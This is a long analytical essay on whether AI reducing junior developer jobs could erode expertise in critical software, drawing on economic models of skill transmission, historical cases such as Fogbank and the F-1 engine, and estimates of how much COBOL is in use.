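Few junior developers ever go on to maintain an operating system or a compiler, so the effect of a 20% fall in junior jobs on the future number of experts in foundational software depends on which jobs are lost. Suppose 1,000 juniors start work in a year and five of them would eventually become such experts. If employers drop the 200 who are least interested in how computers work, there may still be five. If they drop 200 at random, there will be about four. If the cuts fall on the few teams that train people for this work, there may be none.

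Employment records give only hints about which of these is happening. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell most for graduates of middle-ranking universities, and less for those from the most and least prestigious ones. That suggests employers are not cutting at random, although a university's prestige is a poor guide to which graduates will enjoy working on a compiler. The Danish finding that only small firms cut back would be reassuring if it held elsewhere, because large technology companies pay many of the people who maintain widely shared software.

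Official statistics hardly help, because they do not separately count the people who maintain operating systems and compilers. The household survey that Crane and Soto used puts developers of applications and of systems software in one category. ADP's job codes have a category for systems software developers, but it is the seventh-largest occupation in the most exposed fifth, ahead of receptionists and office clerks, so it must include far more people than those few maintainers. If the only maintainer of a critical open-source project retired with no successor, no national employment figure would show the loss.

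## Economic models of skill passing between generations

When employers take on fewer beginners, the number of experts holds steady for years, because the people who qualify this year started training long ago. A small calculation with made-up round numbers shows how slowly the shortage appears and goes away.

Suppose a profession has 100 experts. Each year 4% of them retire and four newly trained people qualify, so the number stays at 100. Training takes eight years. If employers halve the number of beginners they hire, four people still qualify in each of the next eight years, because they started before the cut. From the ninth year only two qualify annually, and the number of experts falls to 98, then to about 96. It gradually approaches 50, where two experts would retire and two would qualify each year. The profession has 50 + 50 × 0.96^k experts k years after the decline begins.

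| Year | Event | New experts that year | Total experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Employers halve their intake | 4 | 100 |
| 8 | The last full-sized class qualifies | 4 | 100 |
| 12 | | 2 | 92 |
| 20 | Employers notice and restore the old intake | 2 | 81 |
| 28 | The last half-sized class qualifies | 2 | 72 |
| 53 | | 4 | 90 |

By year 20, twelve small classes have qualified, and the qualified workforce has fallen to about 81 (50 + 50 × 0.61). Beginners hired then need eight years of training, so the decline continues to about 72 (50 + 50 × 0.44). Recovering to 90 takes another 25 years.

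If employers cut their intake by only a fifth, about as much as jobs for the youngest American developers have fallen, 92 experts would remain at year 20. Keeping older experts at work helps only a little. With two people qualifying each year, the number would stay at 100 only if the average expert's career lasted 50 years instead of 25. But if AI lets each expert look after more software, 72 may be plenty.

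### Why an employer may not train anyone

Employers may stop hiring beginners even if they foresee a shortage of experienced programmers, because the employer who pays for the training may not be the one who benefits. Suppose a junior programmer's code is worth $50,000 a year to a firm, and teaching the junior takes up $20,000 of a senior colleague's time. At a salary of $30,000, the firm breaks even. If an agent can write the same code for $5,000, the junior's code is worth no more than that, and the firm loses $15,000 a year even if the junior works for nothing. The firm could recover the money later by paying the trained programmer less than they are worth, but a rival could then offer the full amount. Each firm would therefore rather hire experienced programmers than train them. Economists call this a market failure, because each firm's sensible choice leaves all of them worse off.

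Ide (2026), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, cites evidence of this from software. Emanuel and colleagues studied a large American firm as its offices closed and reopened. Young engineers who worked in the same place as experienced ones received more feedback, later wrote better code, and were more likely to be hired away by other employers. Fetzer, in *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, suggests that training in Britain's skilled trades has already broken down, partly because workers could easily take their skills elsewhere, but he gives no data.

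The junior could in principle pay the missing $15,000, since the skill may be worth far more than that over a career. Enrique Ide, an economist at IESE Business School in Barcelona, built his model around the reasons this rarely happens.

### How growth can slow while junior jobs survive

People in Ide's model live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Novices are all alike, but experts differ in skill. Each project has one expert and a fixed set of routine tasks. Machines do some of these tasks better than novices would, and novices do the rest. A novice picks up tacit knowledge by working beside an expert and becomes exactly as skilled in the next period as that expert was.

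Novices would therefore accept lower pay to work with a better expert. They have no savings, and they cannot borrow because a lender cannot repossess know-how and a court cannot check what an expert has passed on. They can pay for training only with their labour, so their wage cannot fall below zero. Even at that wage, the best experts have more applicants than places. Ide's zero wage can also stand for a low one, including modest pay for very long hours. He cites junior investment bankers, who routinely work 100 hours a week.

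Let n be the number of novices whom each working expert takes on. Novices and experts are equally numerous, so when n is more than one, some experts get no novices. In Ide's numerical example n is 1.7, and the top 59% of experts (1 ÷ 1.7) teach everybody. The best experts each pass their skill to more than one person, so skill rises from one generation to the next, and in the long run output grows each period by this factor:

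growth factor = n^θ

θ is a number between 0 and 1 that is larger when the very best experts are further ahead of the rest. Ide sets it at 0.5, so output grows by a factor of 1.7^0.5, or 1.30, each period. If a period lasts ten years, as his discount rate suggests, that is about 2.7% a year.

When machines take over more of the routine tasks, each expert needs only 1.2 novices. Every novice still has a job, because experts who previously had no novices can now afford to run projects. But the top 59% of experts have room for only 71% of the novices. The other 29% learn from weaker experts, end up less skilled and have less to pass on. The growth factor falls to 1.2^0.5, or 1.10, which is growth of about 0.9% a year.

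Output still jumps at first. Ide compares output with and without the new machines, t periods after they arrive:

output ratio = (m/h)^d × (n₂/n₁)^−(1−θ) × (n₂/n₁)^(θt)

The first factor is the gain from using machines that are m/h times as productive as novices on the d newly automated tasks. The second is the gain from putting more experts to work. The third is the loss from slower learning, which compounds as t grows. With Ide's numbers, the ratio is 1.41 × 1.19 × 0.84^t. Output is immediately 68% higher than on the old path, about level with it after three periods, and 16% below it after four. Ide chose his numbers to draw a graph, so these results are not a forecast.

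When the best experts choose between a novice and a machine, they consider the novice's labour but not the income that the novice, and everyone the novice would later have taught, would lose if replaced. They therefore have no reason to prevent that loss. If novices could borrow, they would offer to pay for their training places. Because they cannot, experts may automate the work even when the later losses outweigh the gains.

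The opposite can also happen. Ide considers experts who take on more projects as machines reduce the supervision each one needs:

novices per expert = novices per project ÷ supervision time per project

In his example, automation cuts the number of novices on each project from 1.7 to 1.2, so supervision time per project has to fall by 29% for an expert to teach as many people as before. If supervision time adds up across tasks, and a machine's task takes half as long to supervise as a novice's, it falls by only 11%. When machines are far better than novices and automating some tasks also makes the others easier to oversee, experts can take on enough extra projects to make up for having fewer novices on each. The best experts then teach more people, and growth rises.

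So far, the evidence from software points the other way. Chen and Stratton found that code reviews took longer after firms adopted coding agents, so supervision does not seem to be taking less work. A senior engineer who runs several agents at once may also take on more projects without needing novices for any of them. In the model, growth stops once n falls to one, and below one some novices find no expert.

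Ide gives three further reasons why automation might do less harm. Novices learn nothing from some routine tasks, so automating them does not reduce learning. An expert with fewer novices may teach each of them better. New technology can also create junior work. The spreadsheet, for example, replaced clerks' arithmetic but left juniors to tidy the data and check the formulas.

His model supports only part of the worry about critical software. In it, novices always become as good as their teachers and nobody forgets anything, so skill keeps rising as long as n is above one, though at a lower rate. Such a society would improve its software more slowly, but it would not run short of people who understand the software it already has. That shortage could occur only if knowledge faded when nobody renewed it.

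### How shared knowledge can collapse

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) starts from the premise that knowledge goes out of date. It distinguishes general knowledge, which is useful to everyone, from context-specific knowledge about one person's own case. In software, general knowledge would include how a type of database behaves when it runs out of memory, and context-specific knowledge would include why one bank's database ran out of memory last Tuesday. People need both to make a good decision, and in the model context-specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge.

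Learning benefits both the learner and other people. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of an engineer who tracks down a rare bug. The engineer benefits mainly from having a working system again. A clear public explanation of the bug would help many other developers, but the engineer would gain very little from writing it. So people decide how hard to study based only on what they gain themselves.

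In slightly simplified notation, each person chooses an effort e to make this as large as possible:

payoff = a·G(X) + b·G(X)·G(Y) − cost of e

X is the accuracy of the general knowledge that everyone shares, and Y is the accuracy of what the person knows about their own case. G turns an accuracy into the chance of judging well enough, and a and b are fixed weights. A person's accuracy about their own case has three sources:

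Y = Y₀ + k·e + A

Y₀ is what a person already knew, k·e is what they learn through effort, and A is the accuracy of the AI's advice. Because the payoff multiplies G(X) by G(Y), better general knowledge makes studying one's own case more worthwhile, but better AI advice makes it less so, since someone who already has a good answer gains little by improving it.

The shared stock changes from one period to the next like this:

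1/X(next) = 1/(X + C) + D

C is the amount everyone's learning adds to the stock of knowledge, and D is how much the world changes in the meantime, for example when a new version of a library makes old advice wrong. 1/X measures uncertainty, which learning reduces and change increases. If AI advice leads people to study less, C falls, and X falls with it. The lower X makes studying even less worthwhile, so C falls again.

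The effect of better AI on the stock of knowledge depends on how sharply effort responds to its reward. If a 1% fall in the reward cuts effort by less than 4%, the stock settles at a level above zero, which falls gradually as AI improves. If it cuts effort by more than 4%, there is a tipping point. A stock above it recovers to a high level, while a stock below it shrinks towards zero, which Acemoglu and colleagues call knowledge collapse. More accurate AI raises the tipping point. Beyond a critical accuracy, the high level disappears and the stock falls towards zero wherever it started.

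The 4% figure comes from the case where little knowledge is left. As the stock of knowledge shrinks, the effort needed to maintain it falls in proportion to the square of the stock, while the effort people choose falls in proportion to the stock raised to half the responsiveness. When the responsiveness is above 4, the second power is above 2, so people's effort falls faster than the effort needed.

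In this model, moderately accurate AI makes people better off, but very accurate AI can make them worse off. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the resulting policy as a temporary ban on agentic AI until collective knowledge has recovered, followed by a permanent cap on the AI's accuracy. In critical software, such a cap would make AI less helpful with current faults but leave people with more knowledge later.

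### When AI adds knowledge of its own

That result depends on people being the only source of new general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider AI that produces some itself, which they think realistic where a machine can check the answer, as in games, searches for better algorithms and formal proofs. They add a term S for the AI's contribution:

1/X(next) = 1/(X + C + S) + D

When S is above zero, the stock can no longer fall to zero. More accurate advice still reduces human effort and lowers the stock. The paper concludes that its main results hold as long as AI cannot fully replace what people discover.

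The equation also shows how much depends on that condition. If D is 1, the stock can never exceed 1. If people also stop contributing altogether, the stock settles at 0.27 when S is 0.1, at 0.62 when S is 1 and at 0.92 when S is 10. An AI that discovers enough would therefore keep general knowledge near its maximum without any human effort. Programming lies somewhere in between, because a computer can test whether a program gives the expected output, but not whether that output is what the bank and its regulators wanted.

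Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model leaves out older people. Everyone in it belongs to a single generation, lives for one period and studies only for private gain. Real communities include experienced people who teach, correct and write things down because they care about their dependents, their apprentices or their reputation. Robbins borrows the idea from anthropologists who attribute long human lifespans to the help grandmothers give the young. AI advice does not remove experienced people's reasons to contribute, so they would add a steady amount to the stock, as S does, and the stock could not fall to zero.

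This objection is sound against predictions of total collapse but weaker against predictions of decline. Today's older experts were once beginners who learned by doing the work. In the calculation with 100 experts, halving the intake eventually halves the number of older experts too, along with whatever they contribute. Their contribution would last for decades before shrinking, so the objection is strongest for the near future.

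### How many learners a skill needs

Acemoglu and colleagues find that collapse is less likely in larger communities that share what they learn. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, reached a similar view from archaeology and worked out a minimum community size. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. By the time Europeans arrived, Tasmanians used only about 24 kinds of tool, while people across the strait had nearly all of those and hundreds more. People in Tasmania had made bone tools at least 18,000 years ago, but these grew rarer and vanished from the record about 3,500 years ago.

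In Henrich's model, N learners all try to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most do worse than that person, typically by an amount α, but results vary, and β measures how widely. A few learners do better through luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of them. The average skill changes in each generation by

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where ln N is the natural logarithm of N, and 0.577 is a constant that comes from the shape Henrich assumed for learners' results. A larger group is more likely to include someone who outdoes the master. Setting the change to zero gives the smallest group that can keep the skill:

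minimum N = e^(α/β − 0.577)

If the typical loss is seven times the spread, the minimum is about 616 learners (e^6.423). For a harder skill, with a ratio of nine, it is about 4,550. *Chapter 13 Demography*, a tutorial, simulates the model and gets similar figures, 639 and 4,806. With β set to 1, a group of 1,000 would improve at the easier skill by about 0.5 per generation and lose about 1.5 at the harder one. Henrich estimated that Tasmania had 800 to 1,000 learners, and argued that this is why its stone tools became finer while its more complicated tools disappeared.

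Critics have disputed both the assumptions and the history. *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) points out that children in small societies learn mostly from their parents, and that group size stops mattering if they learn only from them. It adds that people can make up for losing gifted teachers by practising more. *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues) replies that the 2004 paper had already covered learning from parents. If only a share p of learning comes from the best person, the whole formula is multiplied by p, which slows the change but leaves the minimum group size unchanged. The reply is convincing on this point unless p is zero. Vaesen's own earlier paper, *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012), had found that Henrich's model largely held under more cautious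 assumptions.

The evidence from real groups is mixed. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) compared 40 farming and herding groups and found richer and more complex toolkits in larger populations, although Collard later co-wrote the critique. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reported an experiment with paper planes in which people who learned from one earlier maker improved over the generations, while those who learned from two or four did not, perhaps because they had too many designs to remember. It also cites an archaeological review that found Tasmanians kept making clothes and canoes after their isolation. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) found that population matters much less if complexity means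 how far a tool's parts depend on one another, which also fairly describes complexity in software.

Henrich's explanation of Tasmania is therefore doubtful, but his formula still helps show where a shrinking group of learners would matter most. A million learners of a programming language could keep up a skill with a loss-to-spread ratio of up to about 14, while the limit is only 3.6 for twenty people maintaining an old system and 2.2 for five. Losing a fifth of the learners reduces Δz by 0.22β in a group of any size, which would barely affect a large community far above its minimum size but could cause a small team close to its minimum to start losing the skill.

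### Which assumptions fit programming

Of these assumptions, the one with the best support in software is that beginners learn by working beside experts. Naur argued for it, and the engineers in Emanuel and colleagues' study improved when they had experienced people nearby. But programmers also learn from books, from other people's code and from mistakes made alone. Ide leaves these routes out of his main model, which probably makes it too pessimistic for programming.

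His wage limit fits less well. The best-known software companies pay new graduates more than small firms do, whereas in the model the best teachers pay least. Those companies also choose the strongest applicants, but in the model all novices are alike. Their juniors' pay could fall far before reaching zero, though minimum-wage laws and the need to pay rent would set a limit well above that.

Nobody has tested whether AI is moving young programmers towards weaker teachers. Ide notes that existing studies do not follow juniors to their next jobs, and relies on press reports that graduates are joining smaller firms. AI could instead be moving juniors towards big firms, since in Denmark only firms with fewer than 100 staff cut back after adopting it. First jobs do matter in academic economics. Ide cites a study by Oyer, which found that new economists who entered a weak job market started at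 lower-ranked institutions and went on to publish less.

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, AI supplies specific knowledge and people supply general knowledge. This looks partly backwards for software. Language models have absorbed a vast amount of public writing about programming, and much of what they lack is local, such as the forgotten reason for a strange rule in a payroll program. Engineers would then still have reason to study their own systems. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider AI that spreads general knowledge as well, and find that the stock of general knowledge still shrinks as AI advice becomes very accurate, unless the gain in sharing grows fast enough.

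Researchers have not measured how strongly programmers' learning responds to AI, so nobody knows whether the response is near the 4% threshold. Shen and Tamkin's experiment suggests that it varies widely between people. The MIT Stone Center notes that professions with mandatory training are less exposed. Medicine has such training, but most countries let anyone write software without a licence, even for a bank.

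Henrich's learners had to make each tool again, whereas a program, as Naur noted, can keep running after the people who understood it have gone, so the loss of skill can go unnoticed. But the code and its history survive, which gives newcomers more to work from than a vanished bone tool would. Nobody has estimated α and β for maintaining a large program, and AI could raise or lower either one. A good AI tutor would reduce the typical loss, but learners would lose more if they let an agent do the work.

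All three models also assume that people remain necessary. Ide's projects need a human expert, Acemoglu and colleagues leave the final judgement to a person, and Henrich's skills exist only in people. Ide notes that AI could learn tacit knowledge itself and teach it on demand, which would make working beside an expert less valuable, but he does not model this.

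## Engineering knowledge that was lost before

The economic models do not settle how hard it is to recover a skill once the people who had it are gone. A few organisations have had to try, and the best-documented cases come from nuclear weapons and rocket engines, where production stopped for years before someone wanted to restart it. These cases are the closest thing to a direct test of the claim that lost knowledge is slow and costly to rebuild from documents.

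### The argument that nuclear weapons could be uninvented

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that designing a nuclear weapon takes tacit knowledge, which exists only in people. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, that knowledge would die with them, though the textbooks would survive. The weapons would then have been uninvented in an "important (though qualified) sense", contrary to the common view that this is impossible because the physics is in textbooks. Someone could still make them again, but would have to reinvent much of the work instead of copying it.

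*Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) quotes a definition of tacit knowledge that also covers things people could write down but have not. An organisation can save that part by interviewing its staff before they leave.

MacKenzie and Spinardi summarised their evidence in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* Some of that evidence comes from the wartime project that built the first bombs. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos, because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

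Other evidence comes from countries that tried to copy the result. In June 1945 a spy at Los Alamos gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American design. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and had Stalin's full backing, yet their copy took four years, slightly longer than the original. Britain's copy also took longer than the original and differed significantly from it, even though British scientists had worked on the American project.

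MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed designers at the two American weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore. The designers relied on simulation programs of up to a million lines, but insisted that these did not replace human judgement. The United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers, and the number was falling fast as people retired. Dennis writes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, that it takes about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a capable designer.

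All of this evidence has other possible explanations. The Soviet Union had to build a whole industry in a country that the war had wrecked, which would have taken years even with perfect instructions. Britain lost access to its American sources in 1946. Designers who say their judgement is indispensable may be right, but they also have an interest in saying so.

Dennis describes a cleaner case inside the United States, where language, country and secrecy played no part. When the government founded Livermore in 1952, its designers had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, and their first two tests still failed badly. But they had set out to make weapons quite unlike those of Los Alamos, so their failures may owe as much to ambition as to missing know-how.

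MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves did not rule out that people prepared to take short cuts could make a crude weapon fairly quickly. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a programme and makes it more expensive, but does not stop it. He adds that tacit knowledge can move into equipment. A standard method of copying DNA once worked only in laboratories that had a technician with "golden hands", but that skill became less important when manufacturers built it into a machine that laboratories now buy. Arms control scholars still use the 1995 idea. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) includes the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

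### Newcomers with a library card

The Nth Country Experiment, a secret American project from the 1960s, is the best evidence against a strong version of the argument. It was named for the question of which country, the "Nth", would be next to acquire nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute at George Washington University, has published the declassified material on it.

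In 1964 Livermore asked two young physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to produce a credible weapon design using only published material. A third joined in 1965, and one of the original two left in 1966. They could use the laboratory's computers but could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, so that nobody could give them hints through facial expressions. The laboratory expected the work to last a year, but it ended in April 1967, after three years.

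Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) makes the strong claim that a lack of scientific know-how was not what kept countries from building nuclear weapons. If so, newcomers with enough time can replace missing experts by reading.

In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (2012), the historian Alex Wellerstein says he thinks this claims too much. He points out that censors removed the passages that would settle whether the design was any good. In the remaining text, the laboratory's reviewers report that their calculations disagreed with the newcomers' figures, and they doubt that the newcomers' confidence was justified. The best-known praise for the design is a remark that one participant recalled decades later. The three newcomers also did not build anything, so they avoided the practical problems of manufacture.

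More recently declassified papers suggest the opposite. James Frank, the Livermore designer who edited the project's report, later told officials that the experiment had succeeded, and a State Department notice called the design workable. Both statements are short, and neither gives a standard for success. Still, Frank had seen the secret assessment, so the newcomers probably did produce a reasonable design on paper.

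They were unusual newcomers, though. When officials asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not. Livermore chose its junior researchers strictly, and these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also had two decades of published research to read, and they knew from the start that the task was possible. They lacked experience in one particular kind of engineering, but they already had the general skills of research physicists, including the tacit ones, which let them use the published research.

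### Relearning how to make Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a material in some American nuclear warheads. Its composition and purpose are secret, but the government's struggle to make it again is publicly documented. The main account comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the warheads, began a programme to refurbish an ageing type and needed new Fogbank. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), the agency had last made the material in the 1980s and had kept few records of the process. Almost everyone who knew how to make it had retired or left. The factory had closed in the 1990s, and workers had since dismantled all of it except a small pilot plant.

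The agency knew all this at the start, and listed Fogbank among the programme's highest risks. It planned three safeguards.

| Plan made in 2000 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Open a new factory by March 2005, leaving two years to relearn the process | The factory opened about a year late, which halved the time for relearning |
| Practise in the pilot plant while builders worked on the factory | The agency ran the pilot plant until 2003, moved the money to other programmes, then paid for some more work from 2004 |
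| Consider an easier substitute material | The agency dropped the idea, confident that it could make Fogbank because it had done so before, and returned to it in 2007 |

Staff at the pilot plant learned that certain techniques strongly affected quality, and adjusted the process. But in March 2007 the agency found problems with the final batches. It declared a "Code Blue", giving Fogbank priority across its laboratories and factories, but still could not fix the problem in time, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008.

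The overrun was $69 million, of which $22 million went on solving the production problems, $23 million on developing the substitute, and $24 million on keeping the assembly plant on stand-by, which included maintaining the skills of its idle technicians. The agency's estimate for the whole programme ranged from $2.1 billion to $6.2 billion over those years, so the overrun was roughly 1% to 3% of the total.

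GAO blamed management. The programme was delayed by almost exactly as long as the factory's opening. The construction schedule had no slack, the agency and its contractor disagreed about safety rules, and the manager who needed the Fogbank had no authority over the people building the factory. After an earlier refurbishment, the agency had warned itself in writing not to assume that "we did it before so we can do it again".

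Bad management and lost knowledge are compatible explanations, since the agency needed the safeguards only because it no longer knew how to make the material. Even if it had carried out the plan, it would have taken two years to relearn something its staff had once done routinely. The $69 million is the extra cost of relearning badly, and excludes both what the agency had planned to spend on relearning and the new factory, which it would have needed anyway.

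The NNSA denied that it had forgotten anything. In answers reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it attributed the trouble to the normal difficulty of starting a complex process from scratch, but conceded that retirements had made this harder. It called the new material "as good as, if not better than, the original product". It had been producing Fogbank successfully since spring 2008.

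Outside experts also disagreed. In the Los Angeles Times article *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters*, the former defence official Philip Coyle said, "I don't know how this happened that we forgot how to make fogbank." Sidney Drell, a weapons expert at Stanford, thought the government's scientific work on the old weapons had gone very well. In May 2009 the Navy still had no refurbished warheads and expected them about two years late, but the agency no longer blamed Fogbank.

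GAO has the better case on the narrow question of whether the agency lost knowledge. With a new factory, a pilot plant and several years of preparation, the agency still could not make usable material in 2007. Its success a year later is equally important, because it shows that people without the original experience could learn to make the material by experiment.

Sometimes an organisation can manage without relearning what it lost. GAO also examined a bomb that needed a plastic the agency no longer made. The agency tried and failed to develop a substitute, which added $11 million to the programme's cost. The military then dropped a requirement from the 1960s that no longer mattered, and the agency salvaged the old plastic from retired bombs.

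### Paying to keep knowledge that nobody is using

Governments can also pay people to stay in practice. When the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, it had to decide what to do with its weapon designers. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, the laboratories' directors eventually agreed that they could keep the weapons reliable without tests if they received as much money as before. The resulting programme, Stockpile Stewardship, began at $4.5 billion a year and has grown to more than $8 billion. It pays for research machines, including the world's most powerful laser, that give designers demanding work.

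The agency let the factory skills needed to make Fogbank lapse even while the laboratories were receiving billions for research. The wider cost of stopping production became clear when the country decided to make weapons again after a three-decade break. Time reported during the Biden administration that the government had already spent about $5 billion overhauling facilities at Los Alamos, and that the laboratory's budget had more than doubled in five years. Most of that money buys buildings, equipment and new staff, so it doesn't measure what the lost knowledge was worth.

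The company that made the F-1 engine, which powered the Saturn V moon rocket, tried a much cheaper method. The Space Review's *Thunder in a bottle* explains that no complete set of the rocket's blueprints ever existed, contrary to a popular story that NASA lost them. The contractors kept much of the technical documentation and had no duty to preserve it once their contracts ended. Builders scrapped the special tools, and much of the know-how was never written down.

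More knowledge survived about the engine than about the rest of the rocket because its manufacturer, Rocketdyne, ran a project to preserve what its staff knew. The company produced twenty volumes on the engine's parts. It also tape-recorded interviews with the people who had designed and built them, asking which parts were difficult and what tricks they had learned.

In 1992 Rocketdyne studied what it would take to make the F-1 engine again. It found 248 employees with F-1 experience still at work and another 76 who had retired but were willing to help. It estimated that restarting production would cost $315 million in 1991 dollars, including $100 million for four test engines and a spare. That was about 18% of what it had cost to develop the engine, $1.77 billion in 1991 dollars.

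Nobody ordered the engine, so the estimate remains untested. Rocketdyne may have been optimistic because it hoped to win the work, and its estimate apparently left out the cost of reopening the special test stands. The estimate also depended on staff who were about to retire. Rocketdyne's best evidence was that in 1989 it had restarted production of the engines for another rocket, the Delta, after a 21-year gap.

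According to Day, in *Burning thunder*, the plans for the F-1 survived, but NASA and its contractors lost knowledge as people retired or forgot how to operate the engines. Researchers at NIST, the US government's measurement institute, had no information about what a corroded piece of an F-1 was made of and had to work it out with a microscope. Yet SpaceRef's *NASA Engineers Resurrect And Test Mighty F-1 Engine Gas Generator* (2013) describes young engineers taking an engine apart piece by piece and refurbishing it. They then fired one of its components, and NASA's *World’s Most Powerful Engine Blazes Path for Space Launch System Advanced Propulsion* presents the test as a starting point for a new and cheaper engine. Restoring an old part is much easier than making a new one, but the project taught people who had never worked on the original engine.

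### What made recovery possible

In the Fogbank and F-1 cases, production stopped completely, so newcomers had no work to learn from. The records were thin because the people who did the work had not needed them. The experts then left within a few years of each other, since most had joined around the same time, when the programme was large.

Those who relearned how to make something knew that it could be made, and they often had originals to examine, as NASA did with five F-1 engines in storage and more on display. They could experiment, and had money to continue after failures. They also had time, because the old product still worked. The year's delay in making Fogbank was awkward and expensive, but the Navy kept its existing warheads and replaced their ageing parts, so no submarine went without warheads.

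It is hard to judge how typical these costs are. Fogbank is famous because it went wrong in a programme that Congress audits. Factories that relearn a process in a month leave no public report, and neither do companies that give up and sell something else. The Delta engine restart may be more typical, but the Space Review's account gives no details of how it went.

Within those limits, the cases support the moderate form of the claim. Rebuilding knowledge took years and cost much more than keeping it, but organisations that really wanted it back and could pay usually recovered it. None of the cases supports Naur's stricter view that a program's theory cannot be revived from documents alone, but none tested it properly, because the people relearning could experiment as well as read.

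### Why software is different

Software has an advantage over a factory process because its source code, the text that programmers write, contains every instruction the computer will follow. A factory's records always leave out something the workers did by habit. Many software teams also keep a history of every change, with its date, author and often a reason.

Experiments on software also cost far less. The Fogbank team needed a pilot plant to find out which techniques mattered, while a programmer can copy a program, change a line and see the effect within minutes, without endangering the original. Weapons designers could not experiment so freely after the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992. Before then, Dennis notes, 10% to 30% of American nuclear tests served to check the designers' simulation programs. For most programs, relearning should therefore take much less time and money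 than it did for Fogbank.

That advantage is smaller for critical systems, because a copy on a test machine does not reproduce the whole system. A payment program's behaviour depends on other banks' computers, years of stored records and customers who do unexpected things. The code also shows what the program does, but not always why. Someone who finds a strange rule can see what deleting it would change, but not whether a regulator once required it.

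Software can lose its tooling too. Turning source code into a running program requires the right compiler and libraries, and sometimes a particular machine. An organisation that has lost one of these, or has lost the source code and kept only the machine code, is closer to the position of the researchers with their corroded piece of engine.

A taped interview about how to make an F-1 part is still accurate because the design hasn't changed, but an interview about a program goes out of date as the program changes. An organisation that wants to preserve knowledge of its software therefore has to keep recording it, rather than doing so once at the end, as Rocketdyne did.

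Engineers reviving an old product are usually free to improve it. The Space Review argues that NASA would not want the Saturn blueprints today, since welding and materials have advanced. But bank customers expect the same balances, to the penny, after a program is rewritten. Programmers replacing an old system therefore have to recover its exact behaviour, including oddities that other systems depend on.

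A factory shutdown is at least a clear warning that knowledge may be lost. The agency identified Fogbank as a risk seven years before its batches failed. A program that keeps running gives no such warning, so its owner may discover the loss only when a fault or a new law requires a quick change, and there is no time to spend a year relearning how the program works.

Finally, the organisations that recovered lost knowledge all had access to plenty of trained people. Fogbank's new makers and the engineers who fired the F-1 component lacked specific experience, but universities and industry had gone on teaching chemistry and engineering. Livermore could choose its newcomers from the best physics graduates in the country. If reliance on AI weakened programming skill in general, a bank trying to relearn an abandoned system would have fewer people able to read unfamiliar code and trace its faults.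 None of the historical cases involved such a shortage, so they may make recovery look easier than it would be.

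## Critical software that few people understand today

Some critical software has depended on a small, ageing group of people since long before AI wrote any code. Much of it is in old government and banking systems, and in free components that one or two volunteers maintain.

### How much COBOL is in use

COBOL, a programming language from 1959, still runs many bank and government systems. Most of these systems run on mainframes, large computers used to process transactions in bulk. COBOL's designers chose plain English words so that managers could read the programs and later programmers could maintain them. *Built to Last* (Hicks, 2020) gives the example of a payroll instruction that begins "MULTIPLY EARNINGS BY TAXRATE".

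Nobody has counted how much COBOL is still running. Articles usually repeat that it handles 95% of cash-machine transactions, 80% of in-person transactions and $3 trillion of commerce a day, and that 220 billion lines are in use. The blogger Polizeros (2017) quotes these figures from a Reuters report. Increment's *It's COBOL all the way down* attributes the 95% to companies that make their living maintaining COBOL systems. Fortune (2023) gives a range of 220 billion to 800 billion lines from OpenText, an IT company that was selling COBOL tools at the time.

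Cobsolete, an anonymous blog, traces the 95% figure to a 1997 survey of 421 mainframe users, which could describe only organisations that owned a mainframe. It traces the line counts to a 1995 forecast by the research firm Gartner that fixing the year 2000 bug would cost $300 billion, at a dollar a line. By its account, other writers took this to mean the world had 300 billion lines of code, added a claim that 50% to 60% of all code was COBOL, and arrived at 150 to 180 billion lines of COBOL.

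The blogger dislikes COBOL, and some of the blog's estimates are just as shaky. For instance, the blogger treats COBOL's score in an index of language popularity as its share of the world's code. But the blog's history of the 95% figure would explain why Reuters was still printing it 20 years after the survey, even though the way people pay had changed a great deal.

A few organisations have counted their own COBOL. Increment reports 343 million lines at the bank BNY Mellon in 2012 and 60 million at the US Social Security Administration in 2014. It would take about 640 organisations with as much COBOL as BNY Mellon to reach a world total of 220 billion lines, and more than 2,300 to reach 800 billion. The higher total is hard to believe because BNY Mellon is a very large bank. The lower one is possible but unproven.

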